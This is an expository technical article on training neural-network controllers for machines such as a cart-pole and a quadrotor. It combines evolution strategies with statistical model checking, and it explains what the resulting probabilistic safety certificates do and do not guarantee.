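# Evolution strategies with statistical model checking: neural-network controllers with probabilistic guarantees

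## Background: learned controllers, simulated scenarios and two ways of using random samples

Evolution strategies and statistical model checking both work by random sampling. An evolution strategy searches for good settings of a neural network by trying random variations. Statistical model checking tests a finished system on randomly chosen cases and reaches a conclusion with a stated probability of error. Together they can train a neural network to control a machine, such as a robot or drone, and then put an upper limit on how often the network fails in simulation.

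Such a limit is needed because engineers usually judge a trained controller by its average score over simulated runs. A controller reads the state of a machine many times a second and issues a command in response to each reading. In a learned controller, a neural network computes the command, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in simulation. Reinforcement learning, the dominant family of training methods, aims for a high average score, but a controller with a high average can still fail in some runs, and the average does not show how many.

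Suppose a run lasts 500 steps and the controller earns one point for every step until it fails. It could average 490 points by completing 98 of every 100 runs and failing at the start of the other two, or by failing after step 490 in every run.

This happens in practice. In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) trained controllers for two machines with four variants of deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with multi-layer networks). The training scores levelled off at comparable values, but testing still found runs in which some controllers failed completely. Such runs are easy to miss because, according to *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), the usual practice is to report an average from near the peak of training, over 5 to 10 random seeds. A controller that fails in 2% of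 runs has about a four-in-five chance of completing ten runs without failing.

### The closed loop: a cart and a pole

Balancing a pole on a cart is the standard example in this field. The pole is hinged to the top of the cart, which rolls along a short straight track, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Neuroevolution strategies for episodic reinforcement learning*, trace the task to early work on machine intelligence.

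Curcio and colleagues use a version of the cart-pole problem with concrete limits for their system Curr-ES, and *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (Cao, Curcio and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same limits. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The controller chooses a force of less than 10 newtons in either direction 50 times a second. It must bring the cart to a commanded position with the pole upright.

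The policy is the controller written as a function: a neural network with weights $\theta$ that maps the observed state $s_t$ at step $t$ to an action $\pi_\theta(s_t)$. A disturbance $w_t$ is whatever else affects the step, such as a gust of air, a sensor error or a motor that delivers slightly the wrong force. In one variant of Curr-ES the disturbances are random errors with a standard deviation of 5% of each sensor reading and 1% of the force limit. The simulator is a function $f$ that computes the next state:

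$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, \pi_\theta(s_t), w_t)$$

This is a closed loop, because each action changes the state that the policy reads next. A slightly wrong push leaves the pole leaning a little more at the next step, so checking each decision in isolation would not show whether the pole stays up.

Each run is evaluated over a finite number of steps, called the horizon $H$. In the Curr-ES trials on a physical cart, $H$ is 1000 steps, or 20 seconds at 50 steps a second. A pole that stays up for those 20 seconds counts as balanced, even if it would have fallen a second later.

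Two measurements come out of each run. The reward is a number that the simulator awards at every step for doing the task well, and the total over $H$ steps is the score of the run. A safety constraint is a limit that the run must never break. Here the cart must stay within 0.35 metres of the centre of the track and the pole within 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) of upright, and both speeds have limits too (2 metres and 4 radians per second). Formally, each constraint is a function $c$ that stays at or below zero as long as all is well, and the simulator adds up only its positive part:

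$$C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \max(0, c_t)$$

For the position limit, $c_t$ is the distance from the centre minus 0.35. A cart that spends three steps at 0.36 metres from the centre collects a total of 0.03, and good behaviour afterwards cannot bring this back to zero. With rewards, a good stretch can make up for a bad one. Reinforcement learning often includes safety in the reward anyway, but Curcio and colleagues keep the two separate in SMC-ES.

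Neither the policy nor the simulator decides where a run starts or what disturbances hit it. A scenario is one initial state and one sequence of disturbances. With a fixed policy, it determines the whole run. So an engineer who has stored a scenario in which the pole fell can replay that fall exactly with the same policy, or test an improved policy on the same scenario. SMC-ES depends on being able to replay scenarios, and Curcio and colleagues give this as their reason for writing out the disturbances instead of leaving them inside a random simulator.

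The choice of scenarios matters more than it may seem. In the single-pole task of Heidrich-Meisner and Igel, the pole always starts at 0.07 radians, and a controller succeeds if it balances the pole for 100,000 steps of 0.02 seconds, which is more than half an hour. Even such a long success from one starting angle is little evidence of how the controller would perform from others.

The tester draws scenarios from a chosen probability distribution, called the scenario distribution. For example, initial states might be spread evenly over some region, with random sensor errors at every step. A violation is a run that breaks a safety constraint or earns less than a promised minimum reward. The violation probability, which the average score does not determine, is the chance that a scenario drawn from the distribution leads to a violation.

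### Model checking, exhaustive and statistical

Model checking tests whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It dates from the early 1980s and has been used mainly in hardware design. An engineer models the system as a set of possible states and the steps between them, and writes the requirement in a logical language, for instance that two signals are never on at once. A program then checks every state the model can reach, and either finds a sequence of steps that breaks the requirement or proves that there is none. For a finite model, this is a graph search, and a positive answer holds for every possible run of the model.

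The cart has infinitely many possible states, because position and angle vary continuously. A grid over these states with 100 values for each of the four numbers would have 100 million points, which a computer can handle. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a ten-dimensional state for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, and rules out a uniform grid over it as computationally intractable. At 100 values per dimension, that grid would have $10^{20}$ points, and a computer processing a billion points per second would need about three thousand years.

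Disturbances make this far worse. If each of the cart's four sensor readings and its motor force gets a separate random error at each of 1000 steps, one scenario is a list of 5,004 numbers, and no grid can cover a space with that many dimensions. Even a very fine grid would also leave gaps between its points. Covering those gaps requires a bound on how much the outcome can change from one point to the next, and a tight bound is hard to get when a neural network's output feeds back into its own input hundreds of times. Curcio and colleagues point out that, for general nonlinear systems with continuous uncertainty, it is undecidable whether any policy meets all constraints and a given reward level in every scenario, which means that no algorithm can answer the question in all cases.

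Statistical model checking assesses the probability of a violation instead of proving that no scenario causes one. The tester fixes the policy, draws scenarios independently at random from the scenario distribution, simulates each one and records whether it gave a violation. Every run has the same unknown probability of a violation, which the tester can estimate or bound with standard statistics. The number of runs needed depends on how small a violation probability the tester wants to establish and with what confidence. It does not depend on the dimension of the state or the size of the network, though both affect how long each simulation takes.

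The tradeoff is a weaker conclusion. It concerns a probability under one particular distribution, and it can be wrong if the sample happens to contain unusually few failures. Rare failures are especially hard to detect, since a failure that occurs in one scenario in a million will most likely not appear in a sample of a few thousand.

### Evolution strategies: one score per run

Statistical model checking needs a finished policy to test, and an evolution strategy is one way to find it. For example, a very small network for the cart could have four inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output. Cao and colleagues train networks of this size. Such a network has 19 weights, counting the constant terms. The strategy draws 19 small random numbers, adds them to the current weights to make one variant of the policy, subtracts them to make another, and simulates both. If the first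 variant scores 480 and the second 430, the weights should move a little towards the first variant. Each step combines many such pairs, with larger differences in score counting for more.

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel note that the basic form of their method uses only the result at the end of an episode (a run), not the rewards within it. The final result is enough because the random change is made to the weights and stays the same for the whole run, so the score can be attributed to that change. Policy-gradient methods, a large branch of reinforcement learning, usually randomize the actions instead, with a new draw at every step, and then have to work out which of several hundred actions deserve the credit. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) compares simple versions of the two and finds that the variance of the estimated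 direction grows almost in proportion to the number of steps for policy gradients, while the corresponding term for evolution strategies does not depend on the number of steps.

This matters for control, where steps are short. According to Cao and colleagues, reinforcement learning works poorly at high control rates because consecutive states become nearly identical, while a search that uses only the results of whole runs is robust to the rate. Such a search also doesn't require derivatives of the simulator, which may not exist at events such as a robot's foot hitting the ground.

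An evolution strategy gets only one number from each run, so it needs a great many runs. In its standard form it maximises the expected total reward, so it can still produce a policy that does very well in most scenarios and drops the pole in a few.

### A short history of evolution strategies

Evolution strategies began in 1964, when Ingo Rechenberg, Hans-Paul Schwefel and Peter Bienert, then students in Berlin, tried to fold a jointed plate in a wind tunnel into the shape with the least drag. Small random changes, kept only when they helped, avoided the dead ends where systematic changes got stuck. In 2001 Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier published CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which learns during the search which weights should change together. It works best with low to medium numbers of weights, and Heidrich-Meisner and Igel used it in 2009 to train networks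 for pole balancing. In 2017 Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI ran a simpler search on a larger scale, using 1,440 parallel workers to train a simulated humanoid to walk in under ten minutes. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) simplified the method further, to a basic random search that they describe as "at least 50 years old" and often rediscovered. With a few additions, it found policies for the humanoid with average rewards above 11,500, without any neural network. They also reported that the learned policies often did not score consistently high. SMC-ES builds on this basic random search.

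### Why the two methods fit together

Both methods treat the simulator as a black box that takes a scenario and a set of weights and returns a score and a record of broken constraints, so neither needs the simulator's equations. The evolution strategy randomly varies the weights and compares scores, while statistical model checking keeps the weights fixed and randomly varies the scenario. The runs within a batch do not depend on one another in either method, so hundreds of processors can share them. SMC-ES spreads its simulations over a computing cluster for both search and verification.

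The two methods also complement each other. A statistical test can reject a policy but cannot repair it. However, a failed test identifies scenarios in which the policy failed, and an evolution strategy can train on them because it can score a policy on any scenario.

The search and the test also share a weakness, because they normally run in the same simulator. If the simulator has the wrong value for the track's friction, the search will tune the policy to that value and the test will not detect the error. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that whether their guarantees hold on real machines depends on how faithful the simulation is.

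Four systems have combined the methods so far in the line of work that leads to very small verified controllers:

- May 2020: SNES (Safe Neural Evolutionary Strategies). Belzner and Wirsing (2020), in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning*, use a Bayesian form of statistical model checking during training, to shift the emphasis between reward and safety, and again afterwards to verify the result.
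- July 2026: SMC-ES. Curcio and colleagues alternate search and test, and add the failing scenarios to the training set.
- August 2026: Curr-ES (Curriculum ES). Curcio and colleagues put the SMC-ES loop inside a larger one that widens the set of initial states step by step, and try the policies on a physical cart and quadrotor.
- October 2026: Micro Neural Policies. Cao and colleagues apply the Curr-ES procedure to networks small enough for a microcontroller with a few kilobytes of memory.

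## What the certificate says

The certificate guarantees, with confidence at least $1-\delta$, that the policy's violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$. This is weaker than what an engineer would like, which is a policy that never fails. In SMC-ES, Curcio and colleagues first formulate that stronger requirement as a mathematical problem, then relax it until a computer can test the result.

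### The ideal problem

Let $J_\theta(s_0,\mathbf{w})$ be the total reward over $H$ steps when the policy with weights $\theta$ meets the scenario with initial state $s_0$ and disturbances $\mathbf{w}$. Let $C_\theta(s_0,\mathbf{w})$ be the list of accumulated constraint violations, one number per constraint. The ideal problem is

$$\max_{\theta,\,\gamma}\ \gamma \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_\theta(s_0,\mathbf{w}) \ge \gamma \ \text{ and } \ C_\theta(s_0,\mathbf{w}) = 0 \quad \text{for every scenario } (s_0,\mathbf{w}).$$

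A policy that breaks a constraint in even one scenario is ruled out. For each remaining policy, the largest possible $\gamma$ is the reward of its worst run, so the solution is the policy with the highest worst-run reward. The bound for that policy is called $\gamma^{**}$.

Requiring a policy to succeed in every scenario is a harsh condition, and no policy can meet it in the noisy version of the cart. The sensor errors there follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5% of the reading, so they have no upper limit. Errors of about 20 standard deviations are therefore possible, and they could cancel almost all of every reading. Any policy would then read almost zero from every sensor and push with an almost constant force while the pole fell, so this version of the ideal problem has no solution.

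Curcio and colleagues do not prove that the ideal problem is undecidable in general, but the reason is known from logic. "There are weights such that, for every scenario, the constraints hold" is a sentence about real numbers. In 1948 Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides any such sentence built from addition, multiplication and comparison, though the computation such methods need grows enormously with the length of the sentence. The equations of a swinging pole also contain sines. Gao, Avigad and Clarke recall in *δ-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) that adding the sine function makes even simple sentences of the form "there is an $x$ such that ..." undecidable. The sine of $\pi x$ is zero exactly when $x$ is a whole number, so sentences with sines can express equations in whole numbers, and no algorithm can decide all of those.

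That argument requires variables of unlimited size. A cart on a short track has none, although its network's weights are unlimited in the ideal problem. In 2012 it was an open question whether sentences with sines remain undecidable when every variable has a limited range, though Gao and colleagues thought it plausible. They prove undecidability over limited ranges for a wider class of functions, using a number that is zero if a given computer program runs forever and slightly positive if it ever stops. A computer can calculate this number to any precision and still may never establish whether it is exactly zero. The same difficulty can arise when a policy only just meets a safety limit, with no margin.

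Undecidability means that no single algorithm can settle every case, but particular cases can still be proved. Another option is to relax the problem numerically, as Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014) do in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*. They treat systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, for which the exact question is undecidable even over a limited time. Their method returns either "safe", which is always correct, or "unsafe after some small change to the equations". (Their δ is the size of that change, not a confidence level.) The method still covers every scenario, but its answers are inexact near the boundary between safe and unsafe. SMC-ES makes the opposite tradeoff, using the exact boundary without guaranteeing safety in every scenario.

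### The relaxed problem

A pair $(\theta,\gamma)$ is an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-solution if, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Pr_{(s_0,\mathbf{w})\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(\,J_\theta(s_0,\mathbf{w}) < \gamma \ \text{ or } \ C_\theta(s_0,\mathbf{w}) \ne 0\,\big) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the scenario distribution. The event in the large brackets is a violation. SMC-ES and Curr-ES both set $\varepsilon=\delta=1\%$.

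The certified statement includes the weights, the bound $\gamma$, the distribution and the horizon, so changing any of them requires a new test. Engineers often shrink a trained network to fit a small chip by deleting connections or rounding the weights. Cao and colleagues point out that doing this after verification invalidates the guarantee, because the smaller network is a different policy. They therefore search for small networks from the start.

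### Two different probabilities

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest share of future scenarios that may give a violation. The parameter $\delta$ limits how often a policy that exceeds this tolerance can pass the test because the sampled scenarios happened to miss its failures. Lowering $\delta$ to one in a million would make the test more reliable, but the certificate would still permit violations in 1% of scenarios. In SNES, Belzner and Wirsing likewise separate uncertainty inherent in the environment from uncertainty due to the limited number of runs observed.

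With both numbers at 1%, a policy whose violation probability is above 1% has at most a 1% chance of getting a certificate. This does not make us 99% sure that a certified policy is safe, since a policy that fails once in 110 runs is within the limit. The probability that a certified policy is within the limit can also be far below 99%. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate policies, of which 990 have a violation probability just above 1% and 10 never fail. A test with $\delta=1\%$ may pass about 10 of the 990, and it passes all 10 of the good ones. Half of the certified policies are then over the limit, although the test's error rate is still within 1%. The example is harsh, since policies that fail much more often than 1% of the time are far less likely to pass. But the share of good policies among those that pass depends on what the search produces, which $\delta$ does not measure.

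In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) define confidence for statistical model checking as a whole as the rate of correct results over many repetitions of a procedure. Occasional wrong results are expected because the procedure relies on sampling.

Calculating the probability that a policy is acceptable requires an assumption about how plausible each violation probability was before the test. Belzner and Wirsing start by treating all values from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, update this belief after every run, and use it to calculate how likely the violation probability is to be acceptable. Their confidence therefore applies to the policy itself, but it depends on the starting belief. That belief is cautious, since it gives only a 1% chance that the violation probability is below 1%.

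"Safe in 99% of runs" is also wrong, because it presents an upper limit on the violation probability as a measurement. The true probability could be zero or 0.9%, or 2% if the policy passed the test by luck. The tester observed no violations in the successful test, so Curcio and colleagues print "0%" for the Curr-ES policies and explain that this means at most $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. "Safe in 99% of runs" also leaves out the scenario distribution, which may differ from the one the policy meets in use.

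A correct reading is longer. In at least 99% of scenarios from the chosen distribution, the policy keeps every constraint and earns at least $\gamma$ over $H$ steps, according to a test that passes a worse policy at most 1% of the time. (The last part holds for one verification call. SMC-ES may make several.)

### Why safety and performance form one event

The "or" in the definition counts low reward and broken constraints as a single event, so one test can certify that both requirements hold in the same run in at least 99% of scenarios. If a tester certified them separately, each at 1%, the two kinds of failure could occur in different scenarios, and both requirements would be guaranteed to hold together in only 98% of scenarios. Using two tests would also lower the guaranteed confidence to 98%.

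The joint event matters most when the reward and the constraint conflict. Some of the SMC-ES benchmarks reward a simulated robot for speed but also impose a speed limit. A robot could satisfy the limit by standing still or collect reward by ignoring it, but neither behavior would be very useful. With the joint event, the certified reward has to come from runs that stay within the limit.

The drawback is that the certificate does not show which kinds of failure make up the permitted 1%. They could all be falls, or all be runs that ended a few points short of $\gamma$. To make these near misses rarer, both SMC-ES and Curr-ES lower the bound before testing from $\gamma$ to $(1-\tau)\gamma$, where $\tau$ is a small margin. The certificate then applies to the lower bound.

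### Why the relaxed optimum can be too high

In a hypothetical example with 1,000 equally likely scenarios, policy A for the cart earns 300 points in every scenario. Policy B earns 450 in 995 of them and drops the pole in the other five. The ideal problem excludes B, so $\gamma^{**}$ is 300. The relaxed problem with $\varepsilon=1\%$ allows B, which raises the bound to 450.

Any solution to the ideal problem also satisfies the relaxed one, so the best relaxed bound $\gamma^*$ is equal to or higher than $\gamma^{**}$. Curcio and colleagues call $\gamma^*$ an optimistic estimate and note that smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ reduce the risk that it is too optimistic. SMC-ES may not find the best relaxed solution, so the bound it reports could be above or below $\gamma^{**}$. Up to 1% of runs may score below the reported bound, so it is a lower bound on the first percentile of scores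 rather than on all scores.

The SNES experiments show a learner using this kind of slack. In Particle Dance, an agent earns reward for staying close to a randomly moving particle but must limit its collisions with it. Belzner and Wirsing required at least 85% of runs to respect the limit. The share that did settled just above 85%, and the runs that broke the limit earned more. In their other task, the agent has to reach a target quickly while avoiding a moving obstacle. Quicker runs are also safer in this task, and the policies easily exceeded the requirement. SMC-ES gives the search less opportunity to trade safety for reward, because it accepts a candidate only if it breaks no constraint in any training scenario. But failures outside the training set can still go unnoticed.

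### Four hard cases

Humanoid is a simulated walking figure and one of the hardest standard benchmarks in this area. Curcio and colleagues write that their policy guarantees that it "never falls regardless of its initial state". That would solve the safety half of the ideal problem, which they describe as undecidable in general. Their certificate has $\varepsilon=\delta=1\%$, so it is compatible with falls from one initial state in a hundred. The initial states also come from the benchmark's default distribution, in which the figure always starts upright with small random changes to its pose and speed, so the certificate does not cover a figure that starts halfway through a stumble. The policy did not fall once in the final test and may really never fall from the default states, but the certificate does not establish this.

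The second case is repeated use. If each run has a violation probability of 1% and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 runs is $1-0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. The chance for other values is:

| Violation probability per run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

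A cart that balances its pole in 20-second runs completes 1,440 runs in an eight-hour day. At the permitted limit of 1%, about 14 of them would contain a violation. The true rate may be far lower, but the certificate does not show this. A user who wants at most a 1% chance of any violation in 100 runs needs a tolerance of about 0.01% per run, a hundredth of the 1% used in these experiments.

Failures may also be concentrated in one part of the state space. The violation probability is an average over the scenario distribution, so a policy can fail every time in some set of initial states and still satisfy the certificate, provided that the set has a probability of at most 1%. Such a set can be larger than it sounds. The cart's state consists of four numbers. If initial states are spread evenly over a four-dimensional box, a corner that takes up 30% of the range of each number contains only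 0.8% of the box. The quadrotor's state has twelve numbers, and there a block covering 68% of each range still contains less than 1%. (Curr-ES draws initial states from an ellipsoid, for which the figures differ, but the effect of the dimension is similar.)

Failures are rare if the machine enters such a corner only by chance, but they happen every time an adversary pushes it there or a user's ordinary task begins there. An adversary with a fan can also produce a sequence of gusts that random sampling would almost never produce. Curcio and colleagues acknowledge that the conclusions of simulation-based testing depend strongly on how representative the sampled conditions are. Protecting against an adversary requires a guarantee for every scenario, or at least a test that actively searches for failures.

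Finally, a fall even one step after the horizon does not count as a failure. The policy has no clock among its inputs, so it cannot time a fall for just after the end, but a slow drift could have the same effect. A cart that drifts from the centre by 0.34 millimetres per step is still within its limit of 0.35 metres after 1,000 steps, but exceeds it 30 steps later. The guarantee therefore does not extend to a long run made by joining certified runs, because the second run would start where the first ended, and that state may be unlike anything in the test.

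A longer horizon helps, but an infinite one would make the violation probability useless. Belzner and Wirsing observe that "in the limit every possible event will occur almost surely". If random disturbances give the pole even a tiny chance of falling each minute, whatever its state, it will eventually fall under any policy. They suggest using rates instead, such as failures per hour.

### Is "formally verified" a fair name?

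The title of the SMC-ES paper includes the phrase "formally verified control policies", but "formal" has a strict meaning in aviation software. On its page *Relation to safety standards*, AbsInt, which sells program-analysis tools, quotes the industry's rule that an analysis is formal only if it is sound, meaning that it "never asserts a property to be true when it is not true". A statistical test may assert a false property at a rate of up to $\delta$, so by this standard it counts as testing. The same page quotes the view that testing cannot, in general, show the absence of errors. The numerical method of Gao and colleagues meets the standard whenever its answer is "safe".

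Statistical model checking grew out of the formal-methods community and has its own meaning of "sound". For Budde and colleagues, a sound tool is one whose results are correct at least as often as its stated confidence, whatever the true probability is. Many existing tools don't meet this standard because they rely on approximations based on the bell curve. The usual textbook interval, for example, shrinks to a single point after 50 runs without a failure, putting the failure probability at exactly zero. Within this tradition, SMC-ES has a good claim to be called sound because it has a precisely defined requirement and a theorem that limits the error rate of the test. But the theorem applies only to the test, and no one has proved anything about the individual policy.

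A strict proof is not always better evidence about the machine than a statistical test. Curr-ES starts from a region of initial states that Curcio and colleagues call "mathematically certified". The proof covers every state in that region with no time limit, but it applies to a linear model of the machine that leaves out disturbances and nonlinear effects. The statistical test gives a weaker conclusion, but about a simulator that includes the nonlinear effects and, in the noisy variant, random errors.

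The later papers have largely switched from "formally verified" to "statistically verified", which is a better term and fair to both traditions. Curcio and colleagues mostly use it for the Curr-ES policies, although "formally verified" still appears in places, and Cao and colleagues use it for their small networks. "Formally verified" is defensible if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ appear next to it, but on its own it will lead many readers to expect a policy that never fails.

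## Searching for a policy with an evolution strategy

SMC-ES gets candidate policies from a solver that works on a finite training set of scenarios, $\Sigma$, which starts as a small representative sample and grows when a test fails. The solver looks for weights that break no constraint in any scenario of $\Sigma$ and make the worst reward over $\Sigma$ as high as possible. This is the ideal problem with "every scenario" replaced by a finite list, so a computer can check a proposed policy by running it once per scenario. Finding a good policy is still hard. Curcio and colleagues search for one by extending the basic random search of Mania and colleagues to many scenarios and constraints.

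### Scoring the policy and selecting its worst scenarios

Each iteration begins by running the current policy on all of $\Sigma$. The solver keeps the lowest reward and, for each constraint separately, the largest accumulated violation:

$$\gamma = \min_{(s_0,\mathbf{w})\in\Sigma} J_\theta(s_0,\mathbf{w}), \qquad C = \max_{(s_0,\mathbf{w})\in\Sigma} C_\theta(s_0,\mathbf{w})$$

If $C$ is zero and $\gamma$ beats the best value so far, the solver stores the weights as its new best candidate. The search can therefore pass through unsafe policies before reaching a safe one.

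Next the solver needs a direction in which to change the weights, and for that it has to try many variants of the policy. Running each variant on all of $\Sigma$ would be expensive, so it uses only the Pareto-worst scenarios. One scenario is worse than another, in this sense, if its reward is no higher and none of its violations is smaller, with a strict difference somewhere. The Pareto-worst scenarios are those for which $\Sigma$ contains nothing worse. Here is an invented case with one constraint:

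| Scenario | Reward | Violation | Pareto-worst? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 450 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 300 | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 420 | 0.1 | no |
| 4 | 350 | 0.3 | yes |

Scenario 4 has a lower reward and a larger violation than scenario 3, so scenario 3 drops out. Scenarios 2 and 4 both stay because one has the lower reward and the other has the larger violation. With 100 scenarios and 200 variants, testing every variant on the full set would take 20,000 runs per iteration. Testing them on the two selected scenarios takes 400, plus the 100 runs for scoring the current policy.

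With this shortcut, a variant may do better on scenarios 2 and 4 but drop the pole in scenario 1, and the search direction will not reflect the failure. The solver can detect such a problem only at the next iteration, when it scores the new policy on all of $\Sigma$. Once the policy is safe and every violation is zero, only reward distinguishes the scenarios. By the usual definition, just one of them is then Pareto-worst (unless there are ties), so each step targets only the lowest-scoring run.

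### Variants in opposite pairs

Each pair of variants uses one random vector $\zeta_i$, whose entries (one per weight) come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, scaled by a small number $\sigma$:

$$\theta_i^{+} = \theta + \sigma\zeta_i, \qquad \theta_i^{-} = \theta - \sigma\zeta_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,\tfrac{n}{2}$$

This gives $n$ variants in $n/2$ pairs. Pairs are useful because most of a variant's score does not depend on the perturbation. If the current policy earns 500 and a variant earns 503, only the 3 is informative, and a method that weighted $\zeta_i$ by the whole 503 would need many draws before the 500 averaged out. Subtracting one score in the pair from the other cancels the 500.

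SMC-ES also runs both members on the same scenarios, so any difference in their scores comes from their weights. In the basic random search, each member gets its own random start and disturbances, so one may score higher only because its run was easier.

Each variant now has one reward and one list of violations per selected scenario, and the solver has to combine them, either by averaging or by taking the lowest reward and the largest violation. For scenarios 2 and 4 above, averaging gives a reward of 325 and a violation of 0.15, and the worst case gives 300 and 0.3, which come from different scenarios. The average responds to an improvement in any selected scenario, which makes it good for fast early progress, while the worst case is closer to what the policy eventually has to satisfy. SMC-ES averages in its first round of training and switches to the worst case, with smaller steps, for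 the repairs after a failed test. Curcio and colleagues use the average in Curr-ES.

### Folding the constraints into one score

A comparison between two variants needs one number for each. SMC-ES gets it from an augmented Lagrangian, a standard device for turning a problem with constraints into one without. Write $\tilde J$ for a variant's combined reward and $\tilde C_k$ for its combined violation of constraint $k$. Its score is

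$$h = \tilde J - \sum_{k}\left(\lambda_k \hat C_k + \frac{\mu_k}{2}\hat C_k^{\,2}\right), \qquad \hat C_k = \max\!\left(\tilde C_k,\, -\frac{\lambda_k}{\mu_k}\right)$$

The multiplier $\lambda_k$ adds a penalty proportional to the violation, and the penalty coefficient $\mu_k$ adds one that grows with its square. The maximum matters for constraints whose values can be negative when they are satisfied with a margin. In SMC-ES the violations are totals that are never negative, so $\hat C_k$ equals $\tilde C_k$ as long as $\lambda_k$ is also nonnegative.

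The search direction is the sum of the perturbations, each weighted by how much better its plus variant did than its minus variant:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n/2}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)\zeta_i$$

Take a policy with a single weight, one pair and $\zeta = 0.5$. The plus variant earns 100 but has a violation of 0.2. The minus variant earns 90 with no violation. With $\lambda = 10$ and $\mu = 100$, the plus variant scores

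$$100 - 10\times 0.2 - \tfrac{100}{2}\times 0.2^2 = 100 - 2 - 2 = 96$$

and the minus variant keeps its 90. The direction is $\tfrac12(96-90)\times 0.5 = 1.5$, so the weight increases, towards the variant that broke the constraint. With $\mu = 1000$ the squared term costs 20 instead of 2, the plus variant scores 78, and the direction is $\tfrac12(78-90)\times 0.5 = -3$. The weight now decreases, towards the safe variant. The two variants tie at $\mu = 400$.

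Taken literally, this formula in the SMC-ES pseudocode moves the weights away from the better variant, so anyone implementing it should check the sign. The pseudocode gives odd numbers to the plus variants and even numbers to the minus variants, but weights each $\zeta_i$ by the even score minus the odd one. This must be a slip in the notation, since a search that followed it literally could hardly have reached the rewards that Curcio and colleagues report. In the Curr-ES paper the even numbers belong to the plus variants, so the same formula is correct. The slip may come from the software. The PyTorch routine that performs the update subtracts the gradient it receives, so a program has to reverse the sign of the direction before passing it in.

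### Why there are two penalty terms

In the example, breaking the constraint earns 10 extra points for 0.2 units of violation, or 50 points per unit. Suppose this rate holds for violations of any size. With only the squared penalty ($\lambda = 0$), the score is highest at a violation of $50/\mu$, which is 0.05 for $\mu = 1000$ and stays above zero however large $\mu$ gets. With a fixed penalty of 50 or more points per unit, every violation lowers the score, whatever $\mu$ is.

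The right price is unknown in advance, so the method learns it. Atamna, Auger and Hansen (2016), in *Augmented Lagrangian Constraint Handling for CMA-ES*, use the update

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \mu\, g_c)$$

where $g_c$ is the current value of the constraint. With $\lambda = 10$, the best violation in the example is $(50-10)/\mu$, so the update adds exactly 40 and arrives at 50 in one step. Atamna and colleagues point out that $\mu$ therefore doesn't have to grow without limit, as it would with a squared penalty alone. They raise $\mu$ slightly when the penalty is small compared with recent changes in the score, or when the constraint value is changing too slowly, and lower it otherwise.

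SMC-ES uses a later version of this scheme, from *Linearly Convergent Evolution Strategies via Augmented Lagrangian Constraint Handling* (2017), and gives it the average reward and violations of all the variants. Those violations are never negative, so under the update above $\lambda$ could never fall. It would keep rising as long as any variant broke the constraint, even if the unperturbed policy was already safe. That should push the search towards policies that stay safe when slightly perturbed, perhaps with lower reward.

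The theory behind the scheme covers much easier problems than robot control. Atamna and colleagues tested their scheme on smooth functions of ten variables with one linear constraint, where the distance to the optimum shrank at a steady rate. The 2017 paper proves this kind of convergence for several linear constraints, under certain conditions. A controller, by contrast, has thousands of weights, and its constraints depend on them through hundreds of simulated steps. *Augmented Lagrangian, penalty techniques and surrogate modeling for constrained optimization with CMA-ES* describes cases where the technique failed in tests with up to 28 constraints.

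Curcio and colleagues use the scheme as implemented in pycma, a Python package for CMA-ES. The package can compute starting values for $\lambda$ and $\mu$ from the spread of the first scores, but the developers write in the documentation of the *AugmentedLagrangian* class that these formulas "are taken out of thin air and not thoroughly tested". Poor starting values can slow the search or steer it into a bad region, but they cannot put an unsafe policy into the record, because the solver checks for zero violation directly, without using $h$.

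### The update

A plain update would add $\alpha g$ to the weights, with a learning rate $\alpha$. SMC-ES uses AdamW, a standard optimiser for neural networks, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the direction and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow b_1 m + (1-b_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow b_2 v + (1-b_2)\,g^2$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left(\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + 10^{-8}} - \kappa\,\theta\right)$$

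Typical values are $b_1 = 0.9$ and $b_2 = 0.999$. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and the small constant prevents division by zero. If we ignore the term with $\kappa$, the fraction is almost exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on the first step, so the weight in the example would move by about $\alpha$, upwards for $\mu = 100$ and downwards for $\mu = 1000$. Later, weights whose direction keeps the same sign move by nearly $\alpha$ per step, while those whose direction flips back and forth hardly move.

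The term with $\kappa$ pulls every weight slightly towards zero. Salimans and colleagues include such a pull in their search because perturbations of a fixed size have less effect as the weights grow.

### What the perturbations smooth out

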